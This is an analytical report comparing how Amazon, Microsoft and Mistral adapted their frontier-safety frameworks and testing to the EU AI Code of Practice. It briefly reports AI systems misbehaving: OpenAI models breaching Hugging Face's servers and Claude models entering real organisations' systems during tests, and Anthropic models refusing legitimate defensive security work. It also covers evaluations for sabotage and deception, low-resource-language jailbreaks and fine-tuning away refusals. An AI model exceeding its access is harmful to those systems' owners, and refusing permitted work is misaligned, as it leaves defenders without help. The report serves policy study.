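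METR reviewed the tests of automated AI research. It rescored the model's attempts at six machine-learning tasks and found every solution either broken or much worse than the reference solution. It also searched logs from simulations where several copies of the model worked together or competed, looking for sabotage, deception and attempts to game the task. METR found none, although Amazon's automated judges had flagged behaviour for review in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro.

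The main weakness of the evaluation is that some tests ran with safeguards switched on. In one cyber challenge, content filters blocked the model before it could write a working attack. This result is useful evidence about the filters but weak evidence about the model's maximum capability, which Amazon commits in its framework to measure separately. METR recommended repeating some of its tests with the safeguards off, in case they had hidden what the model could do.

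Despite these weaknesses, the evaluation meets the last condition for a mature framework, which is public evidence that the company used the framework on a real model. Amazon had met that condition, narrowly, before the Code was final. Three public drafts of the Code had appeared by then, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so Amazon may have had the Code in mind. But the paper presents the evaluation as fulfilling commitments Amazon made at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

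### After Amazon signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August that Amazon was among the first 26 companies to sign. About three weeks before Amazon signed, the trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, had criticised the Code as disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Amazon did not necessarily share that view.

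Amazon did not quickly rewrite its framework after signing the Code. In November 2025, its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire on AI governance, still referred readers to the February text for its thresholds, safeguards and security. Asked when it updates its policies, Amazon cited advances in technology, emerging risks and evolving best practices. It described procedures for triaging and escalating incidents but gave no deadlines.

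In January 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) again cited the February 2025 version, with the same three areas. Comparing the framework clause by clause at its publication and six months after the Code therefore reveals no additions to match to the safety chapter. Amazon could have started from a template, an example framework by METR (2025) that was last updated in August 2025 and draws mainly on the chapter. Amazon's promised yearly review was due in February 2026, so any resulting revision would be too late to appear in these documents.

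Amazon's testing did change. Nova 2.0 Lite was part of a new generation of models that Amazon announced in December 2025, and its evaluation can be compared with Nova Premier's:

| Area | Nova Premier, July 2025 | Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026 | Closer to the Code? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Nemesys scored answers to 120 biology questions | Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 people, covering all four weapon types | Yes, through stronger outside testing |
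| Cyber offence | Amazon's security teams | Manual tests in realistic practice networks, with no outside evaluator named | No clear change |
| Automated AI research | METR rescored the model's work | METR reviewed transcripts and scores, plus information on whether the tests understated the model's abilities | Slightly |
| Loss of control | METR looked for sabotage and deception in simulations | No comparable results | No, the published evidence is narrower |
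| Harmful manipulation | No results | No results | No |

The most important finding came from the uplift study, in which Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below the overall weapons threshold but gave participants "meaningful" help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of related topics. This went beyond its written framework, which required new safeguards only once a model reached the threshold. The response is also the clearest published case of an outside test changing how Amazon protected a model.

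However, Amazon published less detail about the larger study. Krishna and colleagues don't report how large the radiological uplift was, how the participants were divided into groups or how close the model came to the threshold. The Nova Premier paper gave refusal rates and average scores. The Code would entitle the AI Office to a detailed justification and samples of the test results only if Nova 2.0 Lite were a systemic-risk model.

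The Nova 2.0 Lite paper also describes the cyber threshold differently from the framework. The framework sets it at helping a "moderately skilled actor", while the paper's introduction to the cyber tests sets it at enabling a non-expert. The paper's wording is more lenient, because a model would need to be more capable to enable a non-expert. A later passage in the paper returns to moderately skilled actors, which suggests loose drafting rather than a deliberate change. Still, the Code's requirement for measurable tiers is meant to prevent this kind of ambiguity.

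Even if the safety chapter applied, Amazon might not have had to publish the evaluation. Nova 2.0 Lite scored within a few percentage points of Nova Premier on the biology tests, so Amazon could have argued that the newer model was "similarly safe or safer" and therefore exempt from outside testing and publication. Nova 2.0 Lite's higher score on chemical weapons knowledge (71% against 66%) and the radiological finding would have weakened that argument. Amazon published anyway, and said it would do the same for later Nova models as they became generally available.

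### Does Amazon have a systemic-risk model?

Amazon calls both models "frontier-scale", which is not a legal category. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* records that Amazon did not disclose Nova Premier's training compute, amount of training data, training time or number of chips. Outsiders don't know the number of parameters either, so they can't calculate whether training took more than 10^25 operations. Nova 2.0 Lite is even harder to classify, though its name suggests a smaller model that used less compute.

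Nova Premier may never have to comply. If Amazon placed it on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is August 2027, and Amazon is already retiring it. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company was dropping most of the Nova family to focus on a single frontier model.

Amazon then released Ergo on 1 December 2026, and for this model a rough estimate is possible. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them to process each token, according to 金 (2026), in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*, a launch report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Only the active parameters count in the usual formula, so the training data needed to reach the threshold is:

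10^25 ÷ (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.0 × 10^13 tokens, or about 30 trillion

Ergo could be above or below the threshold. Its main training run would have used about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, if it trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.3 × 10^25 if it trained on 40 trillion. Further training to make the model better at long tasks would add to either total.

Ergo's capabilities make it a more plausible candidate than the compute estimate alone suggests. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 65.4% on an internal software engineering test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8%). Both are newer than the models the Code's chairs named in 2025 as typical systemic-risk models. But the legal standard rises as the most advanced models improve, and the newer Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% on the same test. If Ergo is above the threshold, Amazon could use that gap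 to argue that Ergo is not among the most advanced models.

Anyone can download Ergo's parameters, unlike Nova's, under a licence that Amazon wrote itself. Amazon can filter what customers do with Ergo on Bedrock, but the extra filters and monitoring it used for the radiological risk in Nova 2.0 Lite would not protect a downloaded copy. So Amazon's case for releasing such a model has to depend much more on what the model can do, and the quality of the capability tests matters more.

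### Did the Code change Amazon's practice?

Amazon signed the whole Code, but whether the safety chapter has ever bound it in practice can only be inferred. Ergo is the strongest candidate for a systemic-risk model. There is no firm evidence that Amazon had such a model on the EU market between July 2025 and January 2026, the period in which its documents can show a change.

The documents show more clearly how far Amazon fell short. Its framework was weaker in the risks it covered than in its procedures. Amazon had a working process and had used it, but the framework did not cover manipulation, barely covered loss of control, and had no incident deadlines or independent oversight. This fits SaferAI's scores, which put Amazon behind Anthropic and OpenAI but close to Google DeepMind.

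The documents also show that by January 2026 Amazon had publicly reported a much larger outside study of weapons risks and extra safeguards against one of those risks, but had not changed the framework's text. Amazon may have written a separate, fuller Framework for the AI Office, which it would not have to publish. Its safety testing of Ergo may also differ from its testing of Nova.

There is little reason to credit the Code with the visible changes. Amazon promised more rigorous studies in the Nova Premier paper, before the Code was final, and the new study improved testing in an area that Amazon's framework already covered. The Code's influence would be easier to see in manipulation and loss of control, which it would have forced Amazon to add, but Amazon's published testing in those areas either stayed the same or became narrower. If a later version of the framework adds these areas,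 California's SB 53 will be another possible explanation for some of the changes.

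## Microsoft: from distributing OpenAI's models to building its own

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, the same month Amazon published its own framework. Both companies had already endorsed the Seoul commitments. But Microsoft had much less to apply its framework to, because its Copilot assistants ran mainly on OpenAI's models. Over the following 18 months, Microsoft began to train large models of its own.

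### The framework of February 2025

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities: helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping someone carry out destructive cyberattacks; and "advanced autonomy", which means completing expert-level tasks, including AI research, without human help.

Microsoft first screens models with a test it calls a leading indicator assessment. It measures general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, on benchmarks where the best models typically score below 70%. The idea is that a model is unlikely to be unusually dangerous unless it is also unusually capable. Microsoft promised to screen any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, and any model whose pre-training used more than 10^26 operations.

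Only models that show frontier capabilities get a deeper assessment, where testers try to draw out the most a model can do. The 2025 version defined frontier capabilities as being significantly better than the best existing models at one ability, or better than them at most abilities. A model that only matched the best existing models could therefore skip the deeper assessment, even if those models were already dangerous.

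The deeper assessment gives the model one of four risk levels for each capability. For cyber offence, they work like this:

| Risk level | What the model can do | What Microsoft must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Gather public information, but not plan or carry out an attack | Follow its ordinary AI rules |
| Medium | Partly automate simple attacks such as phishing for a low-skilled person | Follow its ordinary AI rules |
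| High | Give someone with low to medium skills meaningful help with a highly disruptive attack | Add safeguards, and protect the parameters against most criminal groups and insiders |
| Critical | Help a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert group attack well-defended targets | Add safeguards, and apply the strongest security, parts of which still need development |

Microsoft can release a high-risk or critical-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to medium or low. If they can't, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision, based on a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the benefits outweigh it. This is closer to the Code than Amazon's arrangement, where a warning goes to the executive whose team built the model.

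Microsoft's framework left out two of the Code's four mandatory risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its autonomy levels don't cover loss of control because they measure how much work a model can do alone, not whether people can still shut it down. Microsoft also gave no forecast of when its models might reach a higher level and no deadlines for reporting incidents. It promised outside testing only "as appropriate". Its compute trigger for screening was ten times the AI Act's threshold for a systemic-risk model.

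### When a distributor becomes a provider

Selling access to another company's model does not make a company its provider under the AI Act. When a European customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI must assess the model's systemic risks and report on them to the AI Office. Microsoft has duties for some products it builds on the model, but the safety chapter does not cover those duties.

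Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company can become the provider of a model that someone else developed if:

- it commissions the model and places it on the market under its own name;
- the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, and the company builds the model into a product that it sells there;
- it modifies the model enough to change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly.

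For modifications, the Commission uses a rough test of whether the further training used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is over half the compute Microsoft used in the main pre-training run for its own 2026 base model. Ordinary customisation of an OpenAI model for Copilot would use far less.

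So when Microsoft signed the Code in the summer of 2025, the safety chapter probably did not apply to the most capable models it offered. Whether the chapter applied to Microsoft at all depended on the company's own models.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, in August 2025. It trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips but did not say for how long. At typical efficiency, a cluster of that size needs about three weeks to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, so MAI-1-preview could be on either side of it. If the model exceeded the threshold and Microsoft offered it in the EU, the duties applied immediately, because the 2027 deadline covers only older models.

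The company's next generation is better documented. On 2 June 2026 Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, announced seven in-house models on behalf of Microsoft AI, the division he runs. For the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives both figures that the usual compute formula needs. The model uses 34.7 billion parameters to process each token, and its base model trained on 33.55 trillion tokens:

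6 × 3.47 × 10^10 × 3.355 × 10^13 ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 operations

That is 70% of the threshold, not counting the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason. The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips. If they worked as efficiently as the chips in pre-training, they would have needed about 17 days to add the missing 3 × 10^24 operations. They would probably have needed longer, because most of them generated text for the model to learn from, which is less efficient. Microsoft AI does not give the total compute for this stage, so it is unclear whether MAI-Thinking-1 is a systemic-risk model.

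MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced on 15 October 2026, is much more likely to have crossed the threshold. It uses 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). A model with that many active parameters crosses the threshold after about 21 trillion tokens, and Microsoft used 30 trillion in the main pre-training run for its previous base model.

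The hardware figures point the same way. Pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, as Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports. Microsoft's previous base model trained on the same type of chip at about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per chip per hour, a rate that follows from the run's size and its reported downtime. At that rate:

16,000 chips × 912 hours × 1.5 × 10^18 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

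Even at half that efficiency, MAI-Base-2 would be slightly above the threshold.

Microsoft would also struggle to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. 凤凰网科技 reported that Suleyman told employees it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and needed a quarter of the training compute. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a more modest public statement from November, in which he put the two "in the same ballpark" on OpenAI's test of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better on that test, and Microsoft's model scored 0.819, while OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8.

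MAI-Base-2 is a base model, which Microsoft has to train further before it is useful as an assistant, but the deadline for notifying the Commission comes earlier. Pre-training must have started by about 7 September 2026 to have finished before the announcement. If Microsoft plans to offer the model in the EU, its notification was therefore due by about 21 September and its Framework by about 19 October.

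Microsoft announced seven more models in November, including MAI Code 2 for the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which seems to be for security work (gen-ai.news, *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026*, 2026). If either is derived from MAI-Base-2, the same duties apply to it.

### What Microsoft added to its framework

Microsoft revised the framework in February 2026, between the release of MAI-1-preview and that of MAI-Thinking-1. In the change log of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company describes the new version as an update "following finalization of" the Code, New York's RAISE Act (a state law on frontier AI safety) and California's SB 53. The main changes are:

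| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Closer to the safety chapter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | Weapons, cyber offence, advanced autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation | Yes, but the new risks have no tiers |
| Models to screen | Those aimed at frontier capabilities, or above 10^26 operations | Those that frontier AI laws cover, plus heavily modified models | Mostly |
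| Risk modelling | Brief mention of threat models | Scenarios, likely attackers and technical obstacles for each capability | Yes |
| Outside testing | "As appropriate" | In ways that suit the model's risk; experts outside the development team decide | Slightly |
| Incidents | Channels for reporting concerns | Adds investigations and reports to regulators | Yes, but without deadlines |
| Repeating the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a model's risk | No |
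| Reviewing the framework | Every six months | At least every 12 months | No, it now meets only the minimum |
| Publishing revisions | Where appropriate | Within 30 days if material | The chapter has no such deadline |

Microsoft seems to have taken the two new risks from the Code. Its definition of loss of control matches the Code's almost word for word, and its definition of harmful manipulation is very close.

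However, Microsoft set no risk levels for either. It says only that it is researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. The published text therefore does not meet the Code's requirement for measurable tiers for both. The levels for the three original capabilities did not change, and they still depend on judgements about what counts as "meaningful uplift".

The new rule on which models to screen is stricter in one way and looser in another. A model such as MAI-Base-2, at about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, is above the AI Act's compute threshold but was well below Microsoft's old one. But Microsoft also dropped its specific promise to screen any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, so a very capable model below the legal thresholds could now avoid screening. This becomes more likely as training gets more efficient.

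Microsoft also now screens any model, its own or another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it doesn't know how much compute another company used, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP. Both thresholds match those in the Commission's guidelines, which interpret the AI Act and apply to companies whether or not they signed the Code.

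A few changes weakened the framework. Microsoft made assessments and reviews less frequent and removed a reference to automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is planning something harmful.

### Safety documents for the MAI models

The technical report for MAI-Thinking-1, published four months after the revision, is the best public evidence of how Microsoft tests its own models. It describes extensive work to make the model refuse harmful requests. Safety researchers and outside annotators ran more than 2,170 attack scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns, and used what they found in further training. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside firms also tested the model. They found, for example, that it answered requests in Yoruba, Burmese and other languages that it reliably refused in English, and Microsoft AI added training data to reduce the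 problem.

But structured tests of dangerous capabilities, including tests of how much the model would help an attacker, were "out of scope for this release". Microsoft AI's results on weapons therefore show how often the model refuses, not how much it could help someone who got around the refusals. That gap matters because, in Microsoft AI's own tests, 26.8% of attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded, about the same as for two of Anthropic's models. The internal attack scenarios also excluded software tools, although Microsoft offers the model for programming work that depends on them.

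Microsoft promises in the framework to publish a model's risk classification. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk level and does not mention the framework. It also states that the provider "has not supplied" an acceptable-use policy or a public summary of the data, although the AI Act requires a summary of training content for every general-purpose model on the EU market. The card describes a private preview for selected customers, which may explain some of the gaps.

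None of this proves that Microsoft broke its framework. MAI-Thinking-1 may be below the legal thresholds Microsoft now uses to decide which models to screen, and Microsoft AI says the model does not lead the field. Microsoft may also have screened it without publishing the result. Still, Amazon improved its testing without changing its framework, and published dangerous-capability tests for Nova 2.0 Lite, which is probably also below the threshold. Microsoft rewrote its framework but published no comparable tests.

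Microsoft's general AI governance reports also reflect its new role as a model builder. Its 2026 annual transparency report describes a revised internal standard that separates the requirements for building a model from those for deploying one (Lagonsin, 2026, *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*). In September 2026 the company also opened a public consultation on its own code of conduct for MAI models, which is separate from the EU's Code.

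### Was Microsoft already on this path?

The Code may have arrived just as Microsoft needed a working framework. The company released its first large in-house language model within weeks of signing, and a framework matters much more to a company that builds such models. But Microsoft may have been developing its framework anyway. It traces the framework to the Seoul commitments, and it had four risk levels and a sign-off process five months before the Code. It also wrote in the first version that it expected to revise the document significantly.

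The earlier promises explain why Microsoft had a framework and most of the process in it. The Code better explains what Microsoft added. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements every six months, but it listed no revision in its change log until the Code and the two American laws were final. SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control, so it could explain why Microsoft added loss of control to its framework. It is also the likely source of the 30-day deadline for publishing revisions. But SB 53 does not cover manipulation of large populations, so the Code is the most likely reason Microsoft added that risk.

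The safety chapter probably did not bind Microsoft through OpenAI's models, but it may have done so through MAI-1-preview. By autumn 2026 it almost certainly did bind Microsoft, provided that Microsoft intends to offer MAI-Base-2 or a model built on it in the EU. Microsoft's earlier framework had fairly complete procedures, but it omitted two of the four mandatory risks and lacked measurable tiers and firm commitments on outside testing and incidents. There was also almost no public record of Microsoft using it.

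Since signing, Microsoft has added both missing risks to its framework, though only in name, described its risk modelling and aligned its screening with the AI Act's threshold. It has also relaxed some of its own schedules. The Code deserves part of the credit for the additions, and Microsoft's change log shows the link more clearly than anything Amazon has published. But that credit covers only the framework's text, because Microsoft's published safety work on MAI-Thinking-1 does not show the company applying the framework. MAI-Base-2 will be a better test, since Microsoft can no longer plausibly treat its most capable model as too small for the safety chapter.

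## Mistral: a signatory without a public safety framework

Amazon and Microsoft had both published safety frameworks before the Code appeared. Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, had promised one but had not published it. If the Code mattered most for the least prepared signatories, Mistral should have changed more than Amazon or Microsoft.

In May 2024, Mistral joined the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Mistral did not publish one by then. In mid-2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and other European business leaders called for a delay to the AI Act. Mistral still signed the whole Code in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in Europe Alternatives, an online directory of European software. METR found no framework from Mistral in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers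 still found none in June 2026 and gave the company a failing grade.

Mistral had reason to sign the voluntary code even though it wanted the law delayed. The duties for general-purpose models were about to apply anyway, and EU officials offered signatories simpler compliance and more legal certainty, as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reported. Mistral's signature is therefore weak evidence that it supported the safety chapter.

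Mistral has clearly not kept its Seoul promise, which doesn't depend on the AI Act's threshold. It is much less clear whether Mistral has also fallen short of the Code, because the Code requires a Framework only from companies with a systemic-risk model.

### Do Mistral's models cross the threshold?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how companies train AI models, estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25. Both figures are above the threshold of 10^25, but Epoch rates both as low-precision. It derived the first from the cost of training and a cloud company's prices, and the second from evidence about Mistral's computing cluster and the model's test scores. When Epoch checked its score-based method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put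 Large 2 just below the threshold.

Epoch's estimate for Large 2 does look high. The model has 123 billion parameters, according to the database *Compute-intensive models*, so it would have needed about 29 trillion training tokens to reach that estimate. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released one day earlier. Trained on that many tokens, Large 2 would have taken about 1.15 × 10^25 operations, still slightly above the threshold. The exact figure matters little for now, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024 and any duties for it start in August 2027.

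Epoch's list covers models up to about mid-2025. For the later ones, the usual formula gives the amount of training data at which each model would cross the threshold:

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 | If it is above, when do the duties start? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 14 trillion | August 2027 |
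| Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | 41 trillion | Immediately |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 128 billion | 13 trillion | Immediately, or August 2027 if it shares a pre-training run with Medium 3.0 |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | 49 billion | 34 trillion | Immediately |

Large 3 is probably below the threshold. It has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, and 41 trillion tokens would be more than Microsoft used for the base model of MAI-Thinking-1. The hardware allows a second check. Mistral (2025) trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same maximum speed as the older H100. Nvidia got about 41% of that maximum when it trained its Nemotron-4 340B model. At the same efficiency:

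3,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.41 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 operations per day

Mistral would have needed about 95 days to reach the threshold. That is possible, but long for a single training run.

Medium 3.5 is more likely to be above the threshold. The model uses all 128 billion of its parameters on every token, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites The Decoder. Mistral hasn't disclosed how much data it trained the model on, but its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Ministral 3 3B, a far smaller model, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Training Medium 3.5 on a little more than that would take it over the threshold.

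However, Mistral lists Medium 3.5 as a version of Medium 3.0, which it released in May 2025. If both come from the same pre-training run, Mistral has until August 2027 to comply for both.

Large 4's training compute could be above or below 10^25 operations. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If these worked as efficiently as the similar chips Microsoft used for its 2026 base model, they would have taken about 73 days to reach that amount. Large 4 came out ten months after Large 3, so Mistral had enough time, but it hasn't said how long the run lasted.

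Mistral also kept training Large 4 after a public preview on 6 October 2026. It did three more weeks of reinforcement learning before releasing the final version on 29 October (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). If Mistral used the whole cluster at full efficiency, those weeks added 2.9 × 10^24 operations, though reinforcement learning is usually less efficient. A version of Large 4 pre-trained on 25 trillion tokens could therefore have been below the threshold at the preview and slightly above it at release.

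### Mistral's own classification

Mistral has said publicly how it classifies some of these models. In its *Additional Terms* (2025) for business customers, Mistral promises to label each model that AI laws cover. One possible label is "General-Purpose AI Model with systemic risks".

Mistral labels Large 3 and Medium 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5 as ordinary general-purpose models. It does not give Large 3 the separate label for open-source models, although anyone can download and reuse that model under a permissive licence. This suggests that Mistral isn't relying on the lighter documentation rules for open models. The ordinary label is plausible for Large 3 but harder to accept for Medium 3.5 without a figure for training data.

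The documentation page for Large 4 gives no classification. Even if the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the Commission could designate it based on its capabilities. Mistral advertises the model's "frontier performance", and its strongest results are in cybersecurity, which bears on one of the Code's four mandatory risks. At the preview, Mistral reported that Large 4 ranked among the top five models worldwide on an independent index of how well models find and fix security flaws. It also solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. On a test of reproducing and then patching a real software vulnerability, it scored 82%, the highest of any model, partly because some leading closed models refuse the task.

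Large 4 is further behind in other areas, which would help Mistral contest a systemic-risk classification. The model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, the Code's deadlines have already passed. The public preview probably counts as placing the model on the EU market, because customers could use it through Mistral's online service. Mistral would then have had to confirm its Framework by 22 September 2026 and give the AI Office a Model Report by 6 October, or by 27 October if it supplied an interim version first. Under either deadline, the AI Office should have had both documents before anyone could download the model.

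### What Mistral has published

No Framework, summary of one or Model Report appears on the main public pages where one might expect it. On 3 September 2026 the front page of Mistral's legal centre listed its terms of service, usage policy, privacy policy and similar documents, but no safety framework, according to a capture by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. On 4 December 2026 Mistral's documentation page for Large 4 listed only features and prices. The legal centre also has an AI governance section with files for individual models, so a safety document could be there.

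The closest thing to the safety chapter is in Mistral's customer terms, which took effect on 28 November 2025, about four months after it signed the Code. If Mistral has classified a model as carrying systemic risk, a customer must:

- tell Mistral about a serious incident within 48 hours of learning of it;
- provide information that Mistral needs to assess the model's risks;
- cooperate with safety and security measures;
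- accept that Mistral may withdraw the model if a systemic risk becomes unacceptable.

These terms fit the Code fairly well, with one weakness. After a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the customer has two days to notify Mistral, and Mistral then has two days under the Code to notify the AI Office, so it could take four days for the AI Office to learn of the disruption.

More importantly, the duties don't apply to models that Mistral classifies as ordinary, including Large 3 and the Medium 3 series. The terms therefore show that Mistral had prepared for having a systemic-risk model, but not that it thought it had one.

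Mistral tested Large 4 for misuse before releasing its weights. During the preview, cybersecurity companies, other vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cyber abilities. This is a sensible way to test a model that anyone will be able to modify, and better in this respect than Amazon's tests of Nova Premier, some of which ran with safeguards on.

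But Mistral was still improving the model while these partners tested it. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 28% to 41% between the preview and the release, so at least some of the early testing used a weaker model than the public got. The results Mistral highlights are also mostly about usefulness. The consultancy Booz Allen, for instance, found that Large 4 matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities, which is useful to defenders but doesn't establish how much the model would help an attacker.

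The most relevant safety figure is Large 4's refusal rate on cyber-related requests from three public collections of harmful prompts. Mistral found that the model refused 96.6% on average, more than any other open model in its comparison. Like Microsoft's refusal tests of MAI-Thinking-1, this does not measure how much the model could help someone who gets past the refusals.

Mistral has been even less open about how it builds its models. Stanford researchers' Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scored the Medium 3 model zero on each of the first 26 indicators, which cover training data, computing power and energy. The researchers quote Mistral's help pages, where the company says it doesn't "communicate on our training datasets".

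Mistral's zero score measures disclosure, not safety, and the company has since published the number and type of chips it used for Large 3 and Large 4. But an outsider needs the missing compute and data figures to work out whether the safety chapter applies.

### Mistral's case

In a CNBC interview on 29 September 2026, Mensch said the American safety debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Mistral had no plans to slow down. Mensch argued that AI agents with many tools can do unexpected things, so companies need systems to contain them, and he said Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor their agents.

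Recent events gave him some support. In July Anthropic had described three tests in which its Claude models reached the internet and got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic has the highest-rated safety framework in the Future of Life Institute's index, so a good framework evidently doesn't prevent careless testing.

The day before the interview, though, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, which is the kind of decision a framework is meant to make possible. Mistral may have similar standards internally, but without a public framework, outsiders cannot tell what result would lead it to cancel a release. Monitoring customers' agents also does little about other risks the Code covers, such as help with biological weapons.

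Mistral also argues that open models make their users safer. In June 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that customers in regulated industries worry about losing access in this way. Closed models can also refuse legitimate security work. In July, during testing, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

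This is a strong case for letting defenders have capable models with fewer restrictions. It doesn't follow that developers of such models need less risk assessment, because attackers can download them too.

Mensch also called the American labs' lead "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to narrow it considerably. If he is right, Mistral will find it harder to stay outside the systemic-risk category.

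### How downloadable weights fit the safety chapter

Much of the safety chapter assumes that a company still controls its model after release. Mistral gives up most of that control when it publishes a model's weights.

The clearest example is withdrawal, one of the Code's main remedies for an unacceptable risk. Mistral can stop serving Large 4 to its own customers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Stock presents this as an advantage, since once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". That helps customers who fear losing a supplier, but it also means withdrawal can't remove the risk.

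Monitoring is difficult for a similar reason. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) says that most of the company's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Mistral's terms let it automatically monitor use on its own infrastructure. For customers who run the models themselves, the terms provide for usage reports and audits, which mainly help Mistral enforce its contracts. Someone who downloads Large 3 under its open licence needs no contract with Mistral and so has no duty to report an incident to it. Mistral would have to learn of misuse from researchers, the press or volunteers.

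Safeguards are also weaker because people who have the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, so the 96.6% refusal rate describes only the unmodified version. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open model that others can run alongside a larger one to detect unsafe content. It is useful to a bank that wants to prevent accidents, but someone planning an attack would leave it out.

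The security commitment, which is mainly about preventing theft, matters only until the weights are public. For Large 4, that meant during training and the 23 days between the preview and the release. Even then, Large 4 might have qualified for the exemption for models less capable than one already available for download. It scored 51% on Mistral's own cybersecurity chart, below two other open models at 56% and 57%. But Mistral claims the lead among open models in coding, so the exemption would depend on which abilities count. Europe Alternatives lists several general security certifications for Mistral, but these don't show whether it could stop a well-resourced thief from stealing an unreleased model.

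Open release makes independent testing, one part of the chapter, easier because outside researchers can examine the weights without Mistral's permission and repeat each other's tests. But the Code normally requires independent testing before release, when the results can still affect the decision to release the model.

The safety chapter should require more of Mistral before release than of a company that keeps its weights private, because Mistral can do little once its weights are public. Mistral would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, and show that the risk is still acceptable. A short Framework could meet that standard if it had clear capability limits and good tests.

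### Three explanations for the missing framework

Mistral's silence has at least three possible explanations, and they imply very different things about the Code:

| Explanation | Evidence for it so far | What would help to confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral gave the AI Office a Framework but did not publish a summary | The Code allows this in some cases, and Mistral's customer terms provide for systemic-risk models | A systemic-risk label for Large 4, public criteria for outside evaluators, or a later summary that dates the first version to before 22 September 2026 |
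| Mistral considers all its models outside the systemic-risk category | Its labels for Large 3 and the Medium 3 series, and the compute estimate for Large 3 | An ordinary label for Large 4, with a figure for total training compute |
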